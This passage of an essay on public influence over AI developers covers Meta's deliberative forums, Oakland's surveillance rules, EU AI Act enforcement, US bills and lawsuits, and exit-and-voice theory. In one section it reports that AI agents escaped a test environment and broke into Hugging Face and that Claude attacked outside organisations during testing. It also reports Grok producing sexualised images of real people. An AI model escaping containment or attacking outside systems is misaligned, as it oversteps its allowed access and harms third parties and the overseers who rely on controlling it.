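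In the 2024 forum, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents. The forum consisted of five separate deliberations, with 1,033 people in the control groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Participants supported agents that remember past conversations, respond to emotional cues and adapt to local culture. But they were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making clear what they are doing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

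### What Meta did with the answers

Before the 2023 forum, Meta promised to publish the findings, and it did. It was less definite about whether it would follow them. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the principles people favoured "could then help inform our systems" (Clegg, 2023).

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, credits the forum with influencing notices that tell users about AI activity, the company's approach to chatbot memory, and a decision to give AI agents a more neutral manner by default. Meta gives no dates or documents for any of these, so an outsider can't compare its plans before and after the forum. Memory was also becoming a standard feature of rival assistants, which gave Meta a commercial reason to add it whatever the participants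 thought.

The clearest link between a Meta forum and a product comes from an earlier forum about virtual reality. In December 2022, more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in the metaverse. Meta says these discussions contributed directly to its decision to add "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces, to its tools for creators.

Meta seems to have gone against the 2023 participants on romance. More than 70% in every country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta rules document had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages, but continued to allow romantic role-play with adults. Participants' support for users' freedom is a partial defence of Meta's policy on adults, but not of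 its earlier rules on children, whom the forum's adult participants had not been asked to consider separately.

After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to say more about how it used the results. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also said, in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, that it would call past participants to tell them what Meta had done. That is an improvement on consultations that end once participants submit their responses. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, from March 2026, lists only findings, not any decisions that followed from them.

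The forum on AI glasses could provide a better test. After deliberation, 85.5% of American participants wanted glasses to record only when the wearer directs them to, and 16.0% supported glasses that decide when to record. Meta sells AI glasses, so people can check whether future models record only when directed.

### Six companies and 503 people

In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere in an industry-wide forum on AI agents. The forum had 503 participants from the United States and India. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part.

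The companies brought questions they faced while developing agents. The Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit that had worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, advised them. It also helped vet the briefings, along with the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked AI agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finishing. They also preferred an agent that asks about their cultural norms to one that guesses.

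To judge how precisely such a poll measures opinion, we can work out its margin of error. For a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is at most

1.96 · √(0.25 / *n*)

The margin of error for 503 people is 4.4 percentage points. If each country supplied half of them, the margin for each country is 6.2 points, and a difference between the two countries is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 8.7 points.

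The real margins are wider because people who discuss something in the same group hear the same arguments and influence one another. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by

√(1 + (*k* − 1) · *ρ*)

where *k* is the size of a group and *ρ* measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. With groups of nine and an illustrative *ρ* of 0.05, the margin rises from 4.4 to 5.2 points for the full sample and from 6.2 to 7.3 for one country. None of this covers the error that comes from hearing only from volunteers. A change in the same people's answers is usually easier to detect than these margins suggest, since each person serves as their own comparison.

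The sponsors had promised to publish the findings and discuss them in public webinars, but not to adopt any of them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* presented the forum to companies as a way to improve "product market fit" and build trust with users, so the forum was partly market research. Cohere's chief AI officer said afterwards that the findings underlined the importance of Cohere's existing priorities. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the findings as helping companies understand what people expect, but names no product that any of the six companies changed. The lab planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

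### A deliberation on Colorado's AI law

The Stanford lab's other recent deliberation took its questions from an act Colorado passed in 2024 to regulate algorithms that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a home. In October 2025 the lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the act's proposals, with control groups of 273 and 67. The proposals covered work, healthcare, housing, consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use these systems, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

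The simple formula gives a margin of error of 6.9 points for the national sample and 13.6 points for the Colorado sample. If 60% of the Colorado sample supported a proposal, support across the state could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That range is too wide for legislators to learn much about a close question.

Because the questions came from legislation, participants could consider duties that a company might prefer not to discuss. But Colorado's legislators had not agreed to follow the results and had postponed the act two months before the deliberation. According to the Hoover Institution, the lab later co-hosted a symposium on public attitudes to AI that two members of Congress attended. Talking to legislators may well help, but its effects are hard to trace.

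| Deliberation | Who set the questions | Promise beforehand | Decision traceable to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, October 2023 | Meta chose the topic and countries | To publish the results and let them inform products | Three broad influences claimed by Meta, none with a date |
| Meta, October 2024 | Meta chose the topic | To publish the results | None |
| Industry-wide, November 2025 | Six companies, with Stanford | To publish the results and hold webinars | None |
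| National deliberation, October 2025 | Stanford, using Colorado's act | None by legislators | None |

### What gave people power in Oakland

These pilots had careful methods, so better moderation or a larger sample probably wouldn't have given participants much more influence. Some cities, by comparison, have given the public a formal place in decisions about technology. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) compared 22 documents from three places in the United States.

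Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county reported holding six meetings about the project, but the "community" it consulted early on consisted of staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. No document shows that the families scored by the algorithm took part. The county's records covered questions about data and accuracy, but not the objection that the algorithm treats poverty as a sign of danger.

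Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. Residents spoke against it at several hearings, but the council extended the contract anyway in 2020. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a council vote before the city adopted new surveillance technology, but it allowed exceptions in "exigent circumstances", which the police could define for themselves.

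Oakland, California, requires its council to approve surveillance technology before any city department acquires it. The council must first consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission, and it may approve the purchase only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The police therefore go without the technology unless someone makes the case for it, whereas an AI company's product goes ahead unless someone inside the company decides to stop it.

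Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that Oakland met and the other two places didn't. The first condition in this table is the most important, and the right-hand column gives a possible meaning of each condition for an AI developer.

| Condition in Oakland | Equivalent at a developer |
| --- | --- |
| The law creates a right to refuse before any particular proposal arrives | The developer can't change certain default behaviours without the assembly's consent |
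| The commission is independent of the police | An outside body picks the participants, questions and experts |
| The city has to show that the benefits outweigh the costs | The developer has to justify the change it wants |
| Departments report every year on how they use the technology | The developer publishes yearly tests of whether its models follow the decision |

Oakland's commission isn't a deliberative assembly, since its members aren't chosen by lot. It also only gives advice, which the elected council can refuse. Oakland is therefore evidence for giving public input legal force, but not for any particular way of choosing who provides it.

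Even in Oakland, the right was hard to use. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents it requested. The comparison also relies on official documents, and three places are too few to show how often a right to refuse changes the outcome. Oakland did ban city use of facial recognition in 2019 and predictive policing in 2021, which suggests the commission's legal position had some practical effect.

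Electricity companies in Texas used deliberative polls in the 1990s, after the state's regulator required them to consult their customers about future power sources. Eight companies held polls with Fishkin's help between 1996 and 1998. The average share of customers willing to pay somewhat more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the companies then built wind farms. They could not easily ignore the results, because the regulator was reviewing their plans.

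### The case for binding a developer

In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), the technologist Aviv Ovadya proposed that social media companies hand some of their hardest policy decisions to assemblies chosen by lot. Such assemblies could also decide how a chatbot behaves by default, and their decisions could bind the developer.

The main argument for deliberative assemblies is that AI models affect many people who have no other way to influence them. For example, someone whose face appears in a stranger's AI glasses has no subscription to cancel. An assembly chosen by lot can include that person, whereas complaints come mostly from heavy users and lawsuits from people with lawyers. An assembly is also harder to capture through an organised campaign, because nobody knows in advance who will be in it.

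Making an assembly's results binding would also stop the company from adopting only the answers it likes, which is a weakness of every corporate pilot so far, including OpenAI's collective alignment survey and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. A developer that had to follow the results would have a good answer to politicians who accuse it of building its own politics into its models.

Meta has shown that a company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions. Its Oversight Board, set up in 2020, can overrule the company on whether a particular post stays up, and Meta's rules require the company to comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta funds the board through a trust and can't take the money back. The board's members are experts, though, and its broader policy recommendations are only advice. American company law normally leaves the final decision to directors, but a company's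 founding charter can limit their powers.

One weaker option is to require a response to an assembly's recommendations. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its members have served on earlier assemblies, and they choose the topics for new ones. Parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. A developer could make the same commitment fairly easily.

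Another option is to promise that an assembly's proposal will go to a wider vote. British Columbia's assembly recommended a new voting system in 2004, and 57.7% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, but the government had set a threshold of 60%. The old system therefore survived, although Clegg's announcement mentioned Canada as a place where deliberation had changed the voting system. The assembly still had real power, because the government had agreed beforehand to hold the vote.

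A promise to act on an assembly's proposals is much weaker without a mechanism to enforce it. President Emmanuel Macron told a French assembly on climate change that its proposals would go "unfiltered" to parliament, a referendum or direct regulation. The government then rejected some of them and diluted many others. At their last session in 2021, the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for taking their proposals into account.

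### Four objections

Critics doubt that ordinary people know enough to make binding decisions about AI. The 2023 quiz partly supports them. After a weekend of briefings and discussion, only 37.3% of the Americans could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work, up from 29.5%, and in Brazil the share fell slightly. But people don't need to know how a language model predicts words to decide whether it should flirt with a lonely user. Juries regularly decide cases involving medicine or engineering after hearing from experts. The objection is much stronger for technical questions, such as whether a safeguard against biological weapons works, and I don't think an assembly should make the final decision on those.

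Speed is a more practical problem. The 2023 and 2024 forums each took about six months to publish a report, and a developer may release several models in that time. However, an assembly can decide on principles that outlast a model. Across those two forums, people in nine countries supported chatbot memory with transparency and user control, a preference that doesn't depend on a particular model. A standing panel could answer urgent questions within days. The developer would also need a way to act at once in an emergency, but Detroit shows why it shouldn't decide what counts as one. It could be required to bring any emergency change to the panel within a month or reverse it.

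The sponsor may also steer the result by choosing the questions and paying for the event. Meta's forums covered how chatbots and glasses should behave, not whether the company should release them. The Stanford lab gives figures for ten national samples from 2023 to 2025. In all ten, the share of people who said that AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after the event, by between 1.1 and 11.8 points. The rise could be because people had learned something, because the briefings made AI look good, or because some of them had just tried a chatbot for the first time. An independent body with its own secure funding could choose the topics and hire the organisers, which would answer most of this objection. It would still depend on the developer for information about unreleased products, as Oakland's commission depended on the police.

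The hardest objection to answer is about whose views should count. A global chatbot has users in nearly every country, but the industry-wide forum included people from only two. Opinion can differ greatly between countries, so the result can depend on how much weight each one gets. In 2023, 65.0% of the Brazilian participants supported using people's online activity to personalise answers, compared with 32.1% of the German participants. If the two countries count equally, average support is 49% and the proposal fails, but weighting them by population raises support to about 56% and it passes, because Brazil has more people.

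Developers can avoid some of these disputes by letting defaults vary between countries, but this won't work for matters such as military use, where the people affected may live in another country. An assembly could require a clear majority in every participating country before a proposal binds the developer. With 250 people per country and the wider margin of 7.3 points, a proposal would need at least 58% in each country to be reasonably sure of majority support. This rule would prevent one country from imposing its preferences on the others, but would also leave the developer's existing policy in place whenever the countries disagreed.

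## Regulation, lawsuits and elections

Every developer that offers its models in the European Union has to obey the AI Act, whereas none has promised to obey a citizens' assembly. Public opinion becomes a legal duty like this in several steps. Voters choose legislators, and campaigners and respondents to public consultations try to influence the laws those legislators pass. An agency or court then applies the law to particular companies, which change their conduct or pay a penalty.

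A popular demand can fail at any step. Legislators may never take it up, lobbyists may weaken it during drafting, and the agency may have too few staff to enforce what is left. The AI Act has been through every step except the penalty and has run into most of these problems.

### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, held a public consultation on AI in 2020 and received 1,215 responses. Of these, 352 came from companies and business associations and 406 came from individuals, fewer than one for every million people in the EU.

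The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Millions of people had helped put these models on the agenda by trying ChatGPT, without asking legislators for anything.

Developers tried to influence the drafting of the EU's AI Act. TIME obtained documents in 2023 showing that OpenAI had told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk, a label that would have brought much heavier duties. The final Act doesn't apply that label to them. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising domestic developer to protect.

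The final text of the EU's AI Act kept the binding rules, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. The duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

### What the Commission can demand

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Chatbot users must be told they are talking to an AI.

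The Act therefore covers little of what participants in OpenAI's survey ranked. It has no rules on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and it restricts flattery only when the flattery amounts to manipulation.

The Commission acts through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the office's powers as escalating steps. The office can first demand documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. It can then require changes.

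The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's source code, its weights and any access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may have to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators looked at. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach.

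*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer may instead offer commitments to reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding, which promises in a behaviour document are not.

Members of the public can report suspected breaches through an online complaint tool. If a complaint from a business that builds products on somebody else's model led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear from that business before dropping the case, but the procedure gives individuals no equivalent right.

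### How large a fine could be

The most the Commission can fine a developer, according to *Article 101*, also published by the European Commission, is

max(0.03 · *R*, €15 million)

where *R* is the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. (Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% of turnover for withholding information, but the text of the Act applies the 3% limit to that too.)

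When setting the amount of a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company has made. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of turnover. That is two and a half times the $600 million upper bound for QuitGPT's boycott, and about 31 times the $48 million implied by the organisers' estimate of cancellations.

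Because *R* covers a completed year, the limit lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition cases, a fine in December 2026 could not exceed about $390 million, which is less than the upper bound for the boycott.

A developer should also expect to pay much less than the maximum. If the $50 billion company sees a one-in-ten chance of being fined a third of the maximum, its expected cost is $50 million, almost the same as a year's lost revenue from the cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers estimated. Losing the EU market would cost far more. If the EU supplied a fifth of the company's turnover and all of that depended on one model, withdrawing the model would cost $833 million a month and exceed the maximum fine in less than two months.

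### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

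OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

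By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could do so in December or January, but a spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies.

The Commission may have trouble winning a case because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. If they are right, the Act does not apply to a model before its release, when the company may know less about how to control it.

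The AI Office is also small. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the EU announced 38 more in July. Christoph cites the advocacy group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement isn't good enough, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

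Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how long a case might take. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but did not fine it until December 2025. Christoph argues that platforms nevertheless began to take the law more seriously as soon as the Commission started asking questions.

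### Changes that followed legal pressure

Around the start of 2026, X users were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and it often did. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

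X also said it would stop Grok from generating such images of real people in places where they were illegal, so the law determined at least part of the restriction, though public disgust might have produced the same result without any regulators. The Commission's investigation, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions, can't have caused the change because it opened later that month. The fix was also incomplete, since Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images of people from Grok in February.

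The scandal was shocking and well publicised, and it led to an EU ban within a year on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. Legislators added the ban to a package of amendments to the AI Act that they were already working on, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. The same package delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by 16 months, so people with a less visible problem had to wait longer for protection.

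OpenAI changed its rules for teenagers after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. Three weeks later, with a federal inquiry also under way, OpenAI said it would train ChatGPT not to flirt with users under 18 or discuss suicide with them, even in fiction. It added principles for teenagers to the Model Spec that December. No court had ordered these changes, and OpenAI was also facing much bad publicity, but the suit likely mattered, given the timing.

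### The midterms and the bills in Congress

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, voter surveys suggest this was partly due to worries about AI and data centres. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures. Even if AI did move votes, legislators can learn only vaguely from an election what voters want. For example, they can't tell from a vote against a candidate over rising electricity bills how that voter thinks a chatbot should behave.

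*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on advanced AI that legislators had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm other people in ways nobody intended.

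None of these is law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and the new Congress will need either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to enact a law. Even getting a vote is difficult. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. All three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't meet the request for binding standards.

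The White House can act without Congress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases, and that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop such requirements as easily as Trump introduced them.

States have also passed laws. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 11 minutes. A stricter bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 after many technology companies opposed it. Sanders and Schneier write that California passed its 2025 laws only after placating a "lobbying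 onslaught".

### The suits against OpenAI and its rivals

Voters in most states elect an attorney general, who can sue a company without waiting for a new law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young people and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

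In November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

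The plaintiffs want a court to settle a question that legislators have avoided, which judges are usually reluctant to do. The suit could still be useful if it gets far enough that the companies have to hand over internal documents.

Cohen and Suzor argue that the public needs courts and ombudsmen as well as consultations, partly because a majority may not recognise a harm that falls on a small group. One teenager's parents can sue even if nearly every other user is satisfied. But they need money, a lawyer and evidence, and the developer holds much of the evidence.

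| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it has made developers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Document models and assess risks; no fines yet |
| California's law on safety plans | In force | Publish plans and report serious incidents |
| EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | Requests for information | Answer questions |
| Nine states' suits against OpenAI | Pending | Defend themselves in court |
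| Suit to halt frontier development | Pending | Defend themselves in court |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals | Nothing |

### How developers respond

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules for AI. That sum is about a twelfth of the maximum EU fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover, so spending it could be a good investment if it prevented a similar American law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules.

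Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and that groups favouring safety rules did well. Money may matter more when legislators are drafting a bill, because few voters follow the details. In October Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Legislators need technical help from companies like Anthropic, but those companies have to pay for whatever the law requires.

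Many developers also want federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. They argue that following 50 different sets of rules is impractical. This is a fair complaint about things like reporting forms, but pre-emption would also let developers undo every state's protections by winning once in Washington.

Support for blocking state AI laws has faded in Congress. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another attempt in June, by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. By December, Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place.

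A developer can also use exit against a government by withholding its products from the people that government represents. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. If a company made a fifth of its $50 billion annual revenue in the EU, leaving would cost it $10 billion in revenue a year, so compliance would have to be extremely expensive to justify leaving.

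A threat to withhold one product is more believable than a threat to leave a market entirely, because the company gives up less. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Europeans who miss out on a product may blame their regulators and press them to relax the rules.

Italy's experience suggests that when a developer withdraws a product, the government can sometimes wait for it to come back. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Neither change was much of a burden, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done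 if Italy had demanded more.

In spring 2026, European officials wanted to examine the newest American models. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one, but the Commission had not yet discussed access to Anthropic's models in four or five meetings with the company, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, if needed, once the Commission's powers began in August, as IAPP reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse it access for an evaluation.

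### Can law bind every rival?

Like a pause in development, a costly safeguard may drive customers to rivals that don't adopt it. Suppose it costs $20 million to run and annoys users enough that a developer adopting it alone would lose $300 million in business. The cost of conceding, *c* in the boycott inequality, is $320 million. If a law requires every rival to adopt the same safeguard, the annoyed users have nowhere better to go, and *c* falls to about $20 million. The AI Act's watermark rules, which led some users to threaten to leave Claude, have roughly this effect.

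Boycotts, consultations and assemblies can't bind every AI developer to a safeguard, because they put pressure on one company or depend on each company's consent. Rivals could agree to adopt a safeguard, but any of them could later back out.

A law doesn't bind all competing developers everywhere. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so developers in Asia and the United States also have to answer the Commission's questions. But it can't stop a company from training a model elsewhere and not offering it in the EU. Most of the world's chatbot users can't vote in the EU or the United States, so they have little influence over the laws that matter most to the largest developers.

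Governments may weaken their own rules because they fear that others won't follow. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, EU leaders had not decided by September whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because acting alone could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically. President Trump's irritation at EU fines on American companies adds to that risk.

A law can also have less force than its text suggests. Sanders and Schneier note that Congress passed a ban on TikTok and then seemed to stop acknowledging it. And governments don't always want what the public wants. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for insisting on the kind of limits that QuitGPT's supporters were demanding from OpenAI.

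Regulation is slow, as its critics say. OpenAI took three days to amend its Pentagon contract, while the AI Act took more than five years to become enforceable. Legislators can save time by letting an agency and outside experts work out the details, as the EU did with a code of practice for general-purpose models. But this moves decisions further from voters and gives companies another chance to influence them.

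The threat of legal action can work much faster than the law, as the Grok and Raine cases suggest. But developers respond only if they think a fine or court order could eventually follow. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic and loses because of the research exemption, other developers will have less reason to worry about how they test their models.

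## How the option to leave changes the influence of those who stay

A developer that knows its unhappy users can't leave has less reason to listen to them. Complaining may therefore not protect these users, although a law can. But if leaving is easy, the users with the most to say may already have gone. So it's unclear whether easier switching helps or hurts the people who stay and complain.

### When the best critics leave

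In Hirschman's example of declining schools, the most demanding parents left first. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are demanding. Half of the demanding users would complain about a bad decision, compared with 2% of the other 900, so the company would get 68 complaints. Then a good alternative appears, and 80 of the demanding users leave, along with 90 of the others. The service has lost 17% of its users, but the same decision would now draw about 26 complaints, a 61% drop.

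A company may be happy to see its most demanding customers leave. Frey and Schneider recall Hirschman's "lazy monopolist", a firm that benefits when those customers have somewhere else to go, because the ones who stay put up with more.

East Germany's government used the same effect deliberately by encouraging some of its loudest opponents to move to West Germany. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* draws on more than 20,000 pages of the state's emigration files and finds that active opponents were more likely to get permission to leave, although they were also more likely to be punished for applying.

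*Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, looks for a much slower effect. More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. Where emigration in that period was one standard deviation higher, the Nazi Party's later vote share was 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. Waves of emigration for economic reasons had no such effect. That fits the idea that losing political critics does lasting damage, but many other events in Germany over those eighty years could also have affected the vote.

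The example of 1,000 users assumes that people who leave stop complaining, and that their departure doesn't make anyone else more likely to complain. The second assumption eventually failed in East Germany, where departures made those who stayed more likely to speak out.

### How emigration helped protest in East Germany

For decades East Germany seemed to show that exit weakens voice. Even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year moved to West Germany, where they automatically became citizens and could keep their language. After Soviet forces crushed an uprising in 1953, East Germans protested much less than people in neighbouring communist states.

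In 1989 Hungary opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands of East Germans left. Many others stayed and demonstrated, and in December the East German government began negotiating with the opposition. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) argued that exit and voice were now increasing together because the government's failure to stop the departures showed everybody that its authority was collapsing. Some of those who stayed chanted "We're staying here", which activists later told him could mean "You won't get rid of us".

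The departures may also have shown people how unhappy their neighbours were. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the departures gave those who remained something to organise around. In the example above, complaints would return to their old level if the 810 ordinary users who stayed complained at a rate of about 7% instead of 2%.

But if too many people leave, too few remain to organise. Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim had earlier compared East German localities and found that protest rose with emigration up to a point, then fell as emigration increased further.

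Emigration was not the only cause of the protests. Demonstrating probably also looked less dangerous because the Soviet Union had not intervened when Poland and Hungary reformed earlier that year.

### Two models of the threat to leave

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) shows how exit can strengthen voice and also make people less likely to use it. Suppose an organisation's members and leaders have $100 of value to divide if the members stay. If the members leave, they get *a* and the leaders keep *b*, and *a* + *b* is less than $100.

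Members who haven't organised can only accept or reject what the leaders offer, so the leaders offer them *a*, just enough to keep them. Members who have organised can bargain. The model assumes that the two sides then share the gain from staying together equally, so the members get

*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) / 2

Organising is worthwhile only if its cost, *g*, is less than the second term. The table assumes that *g* is $20.

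| Situation | *a* | *b* | Members get if silent | Members get if organised, after the cost | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving is unattractive | $20 | $30 | $20 | $25 | Organise |
| A better alternative appears | $40 | $30 | $40 | $35 | Stay silent |
| Leaders hardly mind losing them | $20 | $60 | $20 | $10 | Stay silent |

A better alternative raises what members would win by organising from $25 to $35, after the cost of organising. But the leaders now have to offer $40 even to silent members, so members no longer gain by organising. They stop using voice, and they are better off than before. How much users complain is therefore a poor measure of their influence.

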